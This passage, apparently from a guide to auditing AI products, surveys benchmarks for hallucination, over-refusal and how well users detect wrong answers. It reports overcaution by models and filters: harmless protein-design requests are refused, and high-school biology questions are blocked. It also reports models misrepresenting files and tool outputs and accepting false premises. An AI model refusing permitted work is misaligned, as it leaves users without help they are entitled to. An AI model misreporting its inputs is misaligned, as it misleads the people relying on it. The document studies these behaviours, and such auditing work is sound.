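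Scores with the same name may not be comparable across reports. Anthropic's June report on Sonnet 5 gives Mythos 5 a net score of 0.53, where 1 is perfect. In September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 0.57 on the public questions but described it as slightly below Mythos 5. The two reports must have used different questions or grading, so comparing the two scores directly would rank the models in the wrong order.

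### False premises

A false-premise question tests whether a model will correct the user. Anthropic asks about each false premise in two ways. For example, a tester who invented a "Treaty of Brackley" could ask directly whether it existed and, separately, which towns Britain gained under it. The model gets credit only if it rejects the premise both times.

Suppose a model rejects 90 of 100 false premises when asked about them directly, 80 when a question takes them for granted, and 76 both times, for a score of 76%. The 14 premises that it rejected directly but accepted when a question assumed them are more useful to a developer. The model could identify those errors but went along with them anyway, so teaching it more facts wouldn't help. Pupils rarely ask whether a thing exists before asking about it, so the auditor of the homework service should also publish the 80% figure. Both figures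 should appear with the model's results on matching questions whose premises are true.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on this test, followed by Mythos 5, Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's earlier report on Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 80.0% for that model, 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. If the earlier results were scored the same way, even Mythos Preview accepted one in five false premises in at least one form.

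Anthropic also gave models science and mathematics problems in which the user proposes a wrong answer, sometimes with pressure to accept it. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview scored about the same, and both beat every Opus model, including Opus 4.8. The order probably changed because the model also has to solve the problem in this version. A model that is better at solving the problems will score higher even if it is no more willing to disagree. An auditor can separate problem-solving ability from willingness to disagree by asking the same problems with no suggested answer. If accuracy is 85% without the suggestion and 78% with it, the suggestion lowers accuracy by 7 points.

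Anthropic's later reports on Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 do not include a separate false-premise test, so anyone deploying those models needs to run their own.

In the experiment with 350 short questions described earlier, models declined more often on invented items than on real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues, who ran the experiment, suggest this is because the training data contains nothing about an invented title but just enough about an obscure one to make a guess worthwhile. A false-premise test built only from invented names may therefore be too easy. False claims about real people and events, such as the claim that Marie Curie turned down a prize, are a useful addition.

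### Fidelity to a document

To test fidelity, an auditor gives the model a document, asks for a summary or an answer, and checks each claim in the reply against the document. The AI company Vectara has published a leaderboard of such tests since 2023, originally using a small model trained to detect unsupported statements. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes Vectara's later method, FaithJudge, which gives a model grader human-labelled examples of hallucinations. FaithJudge covers summaries, question answering and text written from data. Vectara has also replaced the documents on its main leaderboard with a larger and harder set, so older hallucination rates aren't comparable with newer ones.

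A stricter approach gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, applies this rule to 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law, checking the work against the source documents. The rule suits legal work, where a single invented clause could mislead a client. But a model could score low because it invents things or because it fails other requirements, so an auditor using this method should also report how many pieces of work failed only because of a hallucination.

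Recent models seem to be inventing less. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had AI investigators set up about 4,100 test scenarios and scored the conversations for several behaviors, including misrepresenting files, tool outputs and earlier messages. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented these significantly less than previous models. The scores combine how often a behavior happens with how serious it is, so they can be used to rank models but not to estimate how many summaries contain an error.

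### Conversations with sources

Many products now cite sources, but a real and relevant source may still fail to support the claim. *HalluHard* was designed to catch this error. It has 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. After the model answers, another model playing the user asks two follow-up questions. All answers outside programming are graded against the sources the model cites.

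To grade a response, one model extracts claims with their citations, and another searches for the cited sources and retrieves the full text, including PDFs. A grader then decides whether each source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a well-known set of factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The SimpleQA paper exists, but it specifies that the answers should not change over time.

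Two postgraduates spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims to check the grader. They agreed on 92.5% of the judgements about content, and the grader's judgements matched their shared verdict on 87.9%. That is a good result for such difficult work, but the claims came from only ten responses, all about research.

The table shows the hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested with and without web search. Newer models have since replaced both.

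| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

A true statement with the wrong citation also counts as a failure, so an 84% rate doesn't mean that 84% of the claims were false. The averages also mix two units. The rates in the first three rows are shares of claims, while the programming rate is the share of responses that contain an invented package, function or argument.

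On research questions, search reduced invented sources much more than unsupported claims. The share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share that the source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. At least 45% of its claims with search therefore cited a real source that didn't support them, an error that readers will miss if they check only that the source exists. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. This probably explains why Opus 4.5, which cited more encyclopedic pages and fewer research papers than GPT-5.2, did better.

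Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose with each turn in the subjects that required citations, but fell in programming because the follow-up questions were usually narrower. An auditor who asks only single questions will miss both effects, so some items are worth running as conversations of three or more turns, with results reported separately for each turn.

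More reasoning did not reliably lower the rate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium and fell to 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44% and 47% at every level, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. At a constant error rate, an answer with more claims contains more errors.

### How much search helps

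When a product can search the web, its model's score on a recall test such as *AA-Omniscience* may have little to do with what users see, because the model can look up a date it doesn't remember. This is largely true for simple questions. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search, which leaves little room to improve because about 3% of the test's own answers may be wrong.

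The objection is weaker for harder questions. Search halved Opus 4.5's average rate on *HalluHard* but cut GPT-5.2's by less than a third. In two of the eight comparisons, the rate was slightly higher with search, though both increases could be due to chance. Search also changes the kind of error. A model that looks things up may invent fewer facts but misreport more documents, an error that a recall test can't detect.

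Recall still matters in a product with search. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs background knowledge to search well, for example to recognise what an acronym means in context. It also needs to recognise when it should search. Suppose the homework service searches on 70% of questions and gives wrong answers to 5% of those, compared with 25% of the questions it answers from memory. Its overall rate is

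0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 25% = 11%.

More than two-thirds of the errors come from questions where the model didn't search. A developer could reduce them by making the model search more often, without improving the search itself. To identify these errors, the auditor has to record whether the model searched on each question. A separate recall test can then help explain the errors that remain.

### News answers from consumer assistants

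*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, is the largest expert audit of finished AI products. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers about news, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They checked accuracy and sourcing, and whether each answer gave enough context and separated opinion from fact.

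The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and major accuracy problems 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

The 45% figure includes missing sources and missing context, so it is not a hallucination rate. The 20% figure includes outdated information, which may once have been true, so the share of answers with a major invention was probably below 20%. That figure leaves out smaller inventions. The assistants tested are also more than a year old. The method is still a good model for other auditors because it tested products that people use and relied on graders who could recognise a subtle error about their own country's news.

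### Items chosen because a model failed

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra partly on real ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, with identifying details removed. It measured how often new responses contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones, especially at very low reasoning settings.

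These conversations cover real subjects that mattered enough for someone to complain. But they include only errors that a user noticed, so a convincing false date may never get into the test. The selection can also favour a new model. Suppose an old and a new model each make errors in 50 of 1,000 conversations, with 20 conversations in common. If users flag all 50 of the old model's errors, and the old model repeats 45 of them in the test, its error rate is 90%. The new model's error rate is 40%, although the two are equally reliable in ordinary use.

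This effect may partly explain OpenAI's result, depending on how many of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the rates are much higher than in production but doesn't discuss this bias in the comparison. Anthropic does discuss it for its 500 prompts about missing tools, which it originally selected because Opus 4.6 had hallucinated on them, and cautions that Opus 4.6 therefore looks worse than the other models. An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing hard items with a model outside the comparison, or by including equal numbers of failures from each model.

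### What transfers from one test to another

A good result transfers well to new questions of the same kind, as the public and private halves of *AA-Omniscience* show, but much less well to other kinds. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented its inputs less than earlier models, but on recall questions it declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Similarly, Anthropic found that Opus 5 was more accurate than Opus 4.8 but invented facts slightly more often.

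Changing the tools can also reverse how two models rank. On *HalluHard*, GPT-5.2 had a lower average hallucination rate than Opus 4.5 without search but a higher one with search. Rankings can vary by subject within a single test too. Even with search, GPT-5.2 did much better than Opus 4.5 on programming, and when *AA-Omniscience* came out, models from three companies led its six subject areas.

For the homework service, a published recall score is therefore a reasonable way to choose three or four models to try. It can't replace a test with the service's own subjects, tools and kinds of question.

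### Why hard questions do not give an everyday rate

Almost every test in this section uses deliberately difficult items, because good models score about the same on easy ones. The resulting rates therefore apply only to the difficult items.

Suppose 5% of pupils' questions are as hard as those in a test and the other 95% are easy. Two models have the following rates of wrong answers.

| Model | Hard questions | Easy questions | All pupils' questions |
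|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40% | 1% | 2.95% |
| D | 20% | 3% | 3.85% |

Reporting model C's 40% as its everyday rate would overstate that rate more than thirteenfold. The hard test's ranking is also misleading, because model D looks twice as good on that test but gives pupils more wrong answers. The last column can't be calculated from the first, because the hard test doesn't measure how the models do on easy questions or how often pupils ask them.

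To estimate the everyday rate, the auditor needs a random sample of real questions. If graders find 12 wrong answers in a sample of 400 from the homework service, the rate is 3%, with a 95% range of about 1.7% to 5.2%. The sample should include questions the model declined, so the auditor can calculate all three rates. A developer can't learn much about the causes of errors from only 12 of them, so the hard items are still worth running for diagnosis.

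## Measuring refusals of harmless requests

A random sample of pupils' questions will include some that the homework service refused. Some of those refusals are right, because a few pupils ask for help with something dangerous. The others are over-refusals, and they are harder to count than wrong answers because a model can withhold help without openly refusing.

### What counts as a refusal

Suppose a pupil asks how plague spread so quickly in 1348. The service could respond badly in at least five ways.

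| Kind of response | Example |
|---|---|
| Full refusal | The model replies that it can't discuss dangerous diseases |
| Indirect refusal | The model offers to explain medieval trade instead |
| Partial answer | The model gives the number of deaths but leaves out how people caught the disease |
| Needless warning | The model answers fully, after a paragraph about the misuse of biology |
| Filter block | A separate filter stops the question before the model can answer |

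A model can also refuse a task that involves nothing sensitive, as Apple's on-device model has done with harmless summaries. Tests made up of suspicious-sounding prompts will miss these refusals, so the auditor has to test ordinary tasks too.

The over-refusal rate depends heavily on which responses the auditor counts as refusals. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design. Each group of three requests set the same task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled germs. The models directly or indirectly refused 20% of the requests about ordinary proteins. Counting partial answers as well raised the rate to 38%. The models' ranking hardly changed, so the definition matters less for choosing a model than for estimating how often users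 will go without help.

Counting requests blocked by filters can also change how models rank. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, counted the refusals that models wrote separately from the requests that the companies' filters stopped. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult harmless prompts, Claude Opus 5 itself refused 6.2%, the lowest rate of six models, but Anthropic's filter stopped another 17.4%. The total of 23.6% was the third-highest when the other models' blocks were also counted. The user gets no answer in either case, unless the service reroutes blocked questions to another model.

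Keyword rules both overcount and undercount refusals. Across all of Jordan's prompts, harmful ones included, a rule that looked for stock refusal phrases at the start of a reply gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%. Two model graders gave it 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opened with such a phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, which refused in a more conversational style, the rule gave 7.0% and the graders 11.5%.

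Jordan told the graders to judge whether the user got what they asked for. An offer to do a different task counted as a refusal, but a full answer with caveats didn't. A model that is asked what ratio of lemon juice cures cancer and explains that none does has answered the question. Declining to write a leaflet promoting the cure counts as a refusal, even if the model was right to decline. The homework audit could use the same rule and report partial answers, needless warnings and filter blocks separately.

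### XSTest, OR-Bench and their successors

XSTest, from 2023, was the first test designed to measure over-refusal. It contains 250 handwritten prompts in ten categories, all safe but worded like dangerous requests. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be one example. Models refused some plainly safe prompts, apparently because of the wording.

OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 prompts. A language model rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, and other models removed any that remained harmful. Across the 32 models tested, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

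Researchers still use both XSTest and OR-Bench, but not always with the same prompts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an average over 214 XSTest prompts and a hand-filtered set of 962 OR-Bench prompts, so its rates aren't directly comparable with results from the full sets.

Jordan ran a large survey of over-refusal while preparing a study of a persuasion technique. In August 2026, Jordan tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each on 5,914 prompts that the makers of existing tests had labelled harmless. The table shows most of the results. A response counted as a refusal only if both graders agreed.

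| Test | Prompts | Refusals written by the models, lowest to highest | Blocked by Opus 5's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot (harmless part) | 149 | 0–1.3% | 0.7% |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3–1.7% | 0% |
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4–2.8% | 1.2% |
| PHTest (harmless part) | 2,027 | 1.5–5.7% | 3.3% |
| EVOREFUSE | 582 | 2.2–11.9% | 10.1% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2–32.8% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2–45.2% | 13.0% |

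The older tests are close to saturated. On XSTest, the best models refused 1 prompt and the worst refused 7, a gap that could be due to chance. FalseReject (2025) and the hard part of OR-Bench still separate models clearly, though some refusals may reflect reasonable disagreement about whether a request is harmless.

The form of a request can matter more than its topic. Jordan took 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or a script, that a model had refused at least once but not every time. Of these, 263 got an answer every time after they were rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. Pupils mostly ask for explanations, so the homework service may have a low over-refusal rate overall and still refuse many pupils who want a method for a chemistry practical. The auditor should include both forms of request.

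A refusal can also depend on chance and on earlier turns in the conversation. When Jordan sent the refused prompts four more times, between 2% and 15% of them, depending on the model, got both answers and refusals. A looser way of handling disagreements between the graders raised that to between 22% and 35%. Models were less likely to answer these borderline prompts just after refusing an unrelated request. An auditor can measure the refusal rate in new conversations and then repeat some items after a refusal, since a pupil whose question has just been refused will often try another.

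### Scoring harmless and harmful requests together

Because a test with only one kind of request rewards a model for always answering or always refusing, the auditor needs a measure that uses both kinds. A simple one is Youden's *J*:

*J* = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused.

*J* is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for one that refuses both kinds of request equally often. Weidener and colleagues calculated it using requests about their most dangerous group of proteins. But those requests had a legitimate research purpose, so a refusal wasn't always right. The researchers also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful aim, which they thought any model should refuse. The last column shows *J* recalculated with those 15 requests.

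| Model | Ordinary proteins refused | Most dangerous proteins refused | *J* | Openly harmful requests refused | *J* with openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.09 |
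| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 1.3% | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 and Llama 3.3 behave in opposite ways but score almost the same, because neither distinguishes well between harmful and harmless requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from a poor score to the second-best in the table when only openly harmful requests count as harmful. An auditor therefore has to decide what the system ought to refuse before calculating *J*, and should publish both refusal rates beside it. The Claude models' low scores may reflect Anthropic's filters more than the models themselves, since 99.8% of their refusals cited the same safety policy.

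Developers now report both rates. The table shows results from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic tested the model without its production filters, using sensitive prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages.

| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests: API | Claude.ai | Refusals of harmless requests: API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
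| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

On claude.ai, where the system prompt adds safety instructions, every model was safer but refused more harmless requests. Sonnet 5 was the safest there and had the highest over-refusal rate, so its ranking depends on which measure is used. But a model can do better than another on both measures, as Fable 5 did compared with Sonnet 5 on the API. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, but it gives no rates for either.

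Better training may improve safety and reduce over-refusal. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a small model to reason through the harmful readings of a request before settling on a safe answer. It achieved the best balance between safety and over-refusal among open models of its size and type.

### Wrongful refusals when answering from documents

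Models also decline to answer when the documents they are using seem inadequate. This is abstention rather than a refusal based on safety policy, but if the documents do contain the answer, it is just as unhelpful to the user.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and unrelated test of the same name, measured this with deliberately flawed questions and passages. The researchers started with 100 questions that leading models could answer correctly from a passage. Language models then altered each question or passage using 176 techniques to introduce faults such as contradictions, ambiguity or missing facts. Slight alterations left the question answerable, while moderate or severe ones meant that a model should decline to answer. The researchers kept an item only if all the models that checked it approved, and a human expert accepted 93% of a sample.

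For example, a passage might call the same king "William I" in one sentence and "William the Conqueror" in the next. A model should still be able to say when he was crowned. If the passage gives two different years for the coronation, the model should point out the conflict.

GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases in which it should have abstained, but also declined more than 60% of the answerable questions. Models that missed fewer of these cases tended to decline more answerable questions, with a correlation of −0.78. The answerable questions all had slight faults, so GPT-4o would probably decline fewer questions about ordinary documents. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are unlikely to apply to current ones.

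Muhamed and colleagues also checked whether a model gave the right reason for abstaining. Claude 4 Sonnet did so in 73.0% of the cases that called for abstention, but in only 36.1% on a second test with ten passages per question. A wrong reason can mislead users. If two dates conflict but the model tells a pupil that the date is missing, the pupil may search for a passage they already have instead of looking up the right date. An auditor of a service that answers from documents should therefore include sound, slightly flawed and unusable passages, and grade the explanation as well as the decision.

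### When nearly all requests are harmless

Most refusals can be wrong even when the over-refusal rate is low, because harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.5% are harmful, and refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. It refuses 4,750 of the 5,000 harmful requests and 19,900 of the 995,000 harmless ones, so about 81% of its 24,650 refusals are wrong.

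In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests refused and *f* the share of harmless requests refused, then

share of refusals that are wrong = *f*(1 − *h*) / (*f*(1 − *h*) + *dh*).

The table keeps the same system and changes only who uses it.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals that are wrong |
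|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test) | 475,000 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 19,000 | 29% |
| 0.5% | 4,750 | 19,900 | 81% |
| 0.05% | 475 | 19,990 | 98% |

A developer who looked only at the balanced test would think wrongful refusals were rare. Catching more of the harmful requests would barely help, since when 0.5% of requests are harmful, even refusing every harmful request leaves 80% of refusals wrong. For only half of refusals to be wrong, the service would have to cut its refusals of harmless requests from 2% to about 0.48%.

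The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many wrongful refusals the safety instructions on claude.ai add for each harmful response they prevent. Opus 5 gave harmful responses 2.2 percentage points less often on claude.ai than through the API, and refused harmless requests 0.38 points more often. If those rates held for a million requests, 0.5% of them harmful, there would be 110 fewer harmful responses and about 3,800 more wrongful refusals, or 34 for each harmful response avoided. The real number of added refusals is probably lower, because Anthropic's harmless prompts all concern sensitive subjects and most everyday requests don't. Whether 34 is too many depends on what the harmful responses would have contained.

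### False positives of the filters on Claude models

Anthropic's very low over-refusal rates don't count blocks by its filters, which stop far more harmless requests than the models refuse. In Jordan's survey, the filter on Opus 5 blocked 517 of the 5,914 harmless prompts, or 8.7%. Those prompts were chosen to sound suspicious, so ordinary users would see fewer blocks.

Anthropic has explained that it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It accepted that the filter would block many harmless questions along with the dangerous ones, so that it could release the model while improving the filter. The August 2026 update narrowed the filter and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Everyday health questions and school biology should now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model.

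Neither of Anthropic's published figures for Fable 5 is a false-positive rate. The launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions includes requests that the filter was right to stop. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* also points out that an average is of little use to someone whose work regularly triggers the filter. Anthropic published the 85% reduction without a starting point, so it doesn't show how many biology questions the filter still stops.

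*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an informal test from the launch period, tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The safety classifier blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifier blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, as well as 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. It blocked none in computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

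The overall rate of 36% depends on that choice of subjects. For high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine alone, it would be 71%. The rates are imprecise because there are only 15 questions per subject. Still, the high-school biology result alone suggests a true rate of at least 80%, which fits Anthropic's account.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic has published evidence on both kinds of error. Opus 5's filter lets users look for weaknesses in source code, which Fable 5's filter blocked, but still stops them from looking in compiled programs, where attackers more often work. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5's filter blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's and caught nearly as many harmful requests. The biology announcement states that the new filter still generally catches dangerous requests but gives no rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the 85% reduction let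 more dangerous requests through.

### How many wrongful refusals are acceptable

Weidener and colleagues emphasise the disruption to researchers who use a model to run a long chain of tasks, such as predicting a protein's structure and then designing a molecule to bind to it. A refusal at any step stops the chain, so if each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of refusal, about 40% of chains will fail. The paper also shows that refusing more requests doesn't always make a model safer. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals on ordinary human proteins rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, although the earlier version already refused every request in the most dangerous group. The later version may have been better at resisting disguised requests, which this test didn't include.

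Anthropic argues for strict filters because missing a single request could do serious harm. Its assessments found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. It also argues that capable attackers will present their work as ordinary research, which is easy to do in biology because vaccine makers grow dangerous germs and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from the study of snake venom. Anthropic says that without a broad filter, it would have had to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

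A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. If *p* is the chance that a request is dangerous, *L* the average harm from answering a dangerous one and *c* the cost of blocking a harmless one, a block is worthwhile when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

Suppose a wrongful block costs a researcher £50 of time. If answering a dangerous request does £10 million of harm on average, blocking is worthwhile when more than 1 request in 200,000 is dangerous. If the attacker could get nearly the same help elsewhere, so that the answer adds only £10,000 of harm, the threshold rises to about 1 in 200. The decision therefore depends mainly on how much the model adds to what an attacker can already do, which Weidener and colleagues regard as unsettled. In their test, three models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3, refused only 1 in 75 openly harmful requests, so an attacker refused by Claude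 could still have got help elsewhere. But those models are much weaker than Fable 5, and their help may be far less useful.

This makes a high false-positive rate easier to defend for requests about engineering a virus than for exam questions about giraffes, where both *p* and *L* are tiny. A developer can lower *p* for professionals by checking who is asking. Anthropic runs verification programmes that relax the filters for approved security and life-science users. Pupils can't join these programmes, so the homework service depends on the filter becoming more accurate.

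## Testing whether users can tell wrong answers from right ones

When the homework service refuses a question, the pupil knows to ask someone else, but a fluent answer with a wrong date gives no such warning. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and the pupil has time to look up 20. If wrong answers look just like right ones, those 20 will include 2 errors on average, and the pupil will copy out the other 8. If wrong answers look odd enough that the pupil checks 8 of them, only 2 get through. The service is 90% accurate in both cases. Without any cue, the pupil would have to look up 80 answers on average to catch 8 errors, so the service would save little work.

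Even errors that are easy to check cause harm if nobody suspects them. A lawyer can usually look up a citation in minutes, yet *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public database that listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content by November 2026. Carelessness may explain some of these cases, but a correctly formatted fake citation gives even a careful lawyer little reason to check it.

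### Looking for cues in the text

The less demanding of two tests for detectability uses only the model's answers. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) used it in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, their audit of the language model on Apple devices. The auditor collects and grades answers that the model gave with high confidence, for example 80% or more. A program then measures features of each answer that a reader could see, such as its length, hedging words, number of names and dates, and stated confidence.

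Next, the auditor trains a simple classifier on perhaps 70% of the answers to predict which are right. Logistic regression, a common choice, weights each feature and adds up the results. The auditor then runs the classifier on the remaining answers and reports its AUROC. All answers to the same question must stay on the same side of the split, or the classifier may learn which questions the model gets wrong.

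Many readers would look for hedging first, but it is a weak sign that an answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models without asking them to state their confidence. Each question also had a version that left out a key detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, which gives an AUROC of only 0.56. When the detail was missing, they asked for it about a third of the time and otherwise mostly guessed. They hedged 27% of the wrong guesses, only slightly more than the 22% of wrong answers they hedged when the question was complete.

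### When a result near 0.5 means something

Suppose an auditor tests the classifier on 50 right and 50 wrong answers and gets an AUROC of 0.53. This isn't significantly different from 0.5, but a test this small would miss many useful cues. For values near 0.5, the standard error is approximately

√((*R* + *W* + 1) / (12 × *R* × *W*)),

where *R* and *W* are the numbers of right and wrong answers. Here it is 0.058, so the 95% range is 0.42 to 0.64. The wrong answers might carry no cue at all, or a modestly useful one.

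The auditor needs an equivalence test to show that any cue is too weak to matter. Before the run, the auditor chooses a margin, for example 0.10 on either side of 0.5. Two one-sided tests then check whether the true AUROC is above 0.40 and below 0.60. The result passes if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the interval is 0.43 to 0.63, which fails. With 300 of each and the same observed AUROC, it is 0.49 to 0.57, which passes.

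The margin should reflect how well a signal at that limit could separate wrong answers from right ones. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a signal with an AUROC of 0.60 can catch about 31% of wrong answers while flagging 20% of right ones, which is not much better than flagging at random. At an AUROC of 0.80, it would catch 64% of wrong answers while flagging the same share of right ones. An auditor who chose the margin after seeing a result of 0.62 could easily justify a limit of 0.65 in hindsight.

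A model can pass with an AUROC slightly above 0.5. Pandey and colleagues set the limit at 0.60 and measured 0.55 for the Apple model. The range around that estimate excluded 0.5, so the model's errors did carry a faint cue.

Passing shows only that the listed features don't help, because the classifier uses no others. Other cues may still exist. The classifier can count the dates in a paragraph about Napoleon, but it can't detect that one of them falls after his death. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a more knowledgeable model can detect. The researchers had Llama 3.1 70B read a smaller model's answers to science questions and trained a classifier on Llama's internal activity. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.87, even though the smaller model repeated those wrong answers every time it was asked.

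### What readers notice

In the other test, people judge whether the answers are right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) reports the best-known version. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities.

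The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so the models' confidence contained information about their errors that their explanations didn't convey. On multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately, but the readers' own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

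The models in this study are old, and the researchers chose questions that the models often got wrong. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and those judging the trivia answers were told not to look anything up. A teacher with a search engine would probably do much better, but a pupil using the homework service may be in much the same position as the participants.

An auditor could run a similar test for the service by showing pupils a mix of right and wrong answers and asking how likely each is to be right and whether they would use it. The pupils should have the same time and tools as in ordinary use, and shouldn't know how many answers are wrong. Besides the AUROC, the auditor should report both the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that pupils accept, because a warning that makes them reject everything would also reduce the number of errors they accept.

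### Whether worded uncertainty helps

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested whether people would catch more of an AI's errors if it hedged only when it was wrong. They had 210 people judge recorded moves from a puzzle in which an AI places pieces according to a person's instructions. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and did no better than chance at telling them from right ones (AUROC 0.50). The researchers then added a precise description of the piece to every message and a hedge to the messages about wrong moves. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of the right ones.

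But the researchers knew which moves were wrong. When they based the hedges on the model's own uncertainty, which barely predicted its errors, people deferred to the hedges but did not make better decisions.

A much larger experiment found that readers respond to a confidence label whether or not it is deserved. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about gardening, physics or a blood-pressure drug. People rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63 on a five-point accuracy scale, even though one of the wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day. Among those who saw some indication of confidence, high confidence raised the rating from 3.62 to 3.77, about the same as the difference between wrong and right answers.

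The difficulty arises partly because people interpret the label differently. In interviews for the same study, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source.

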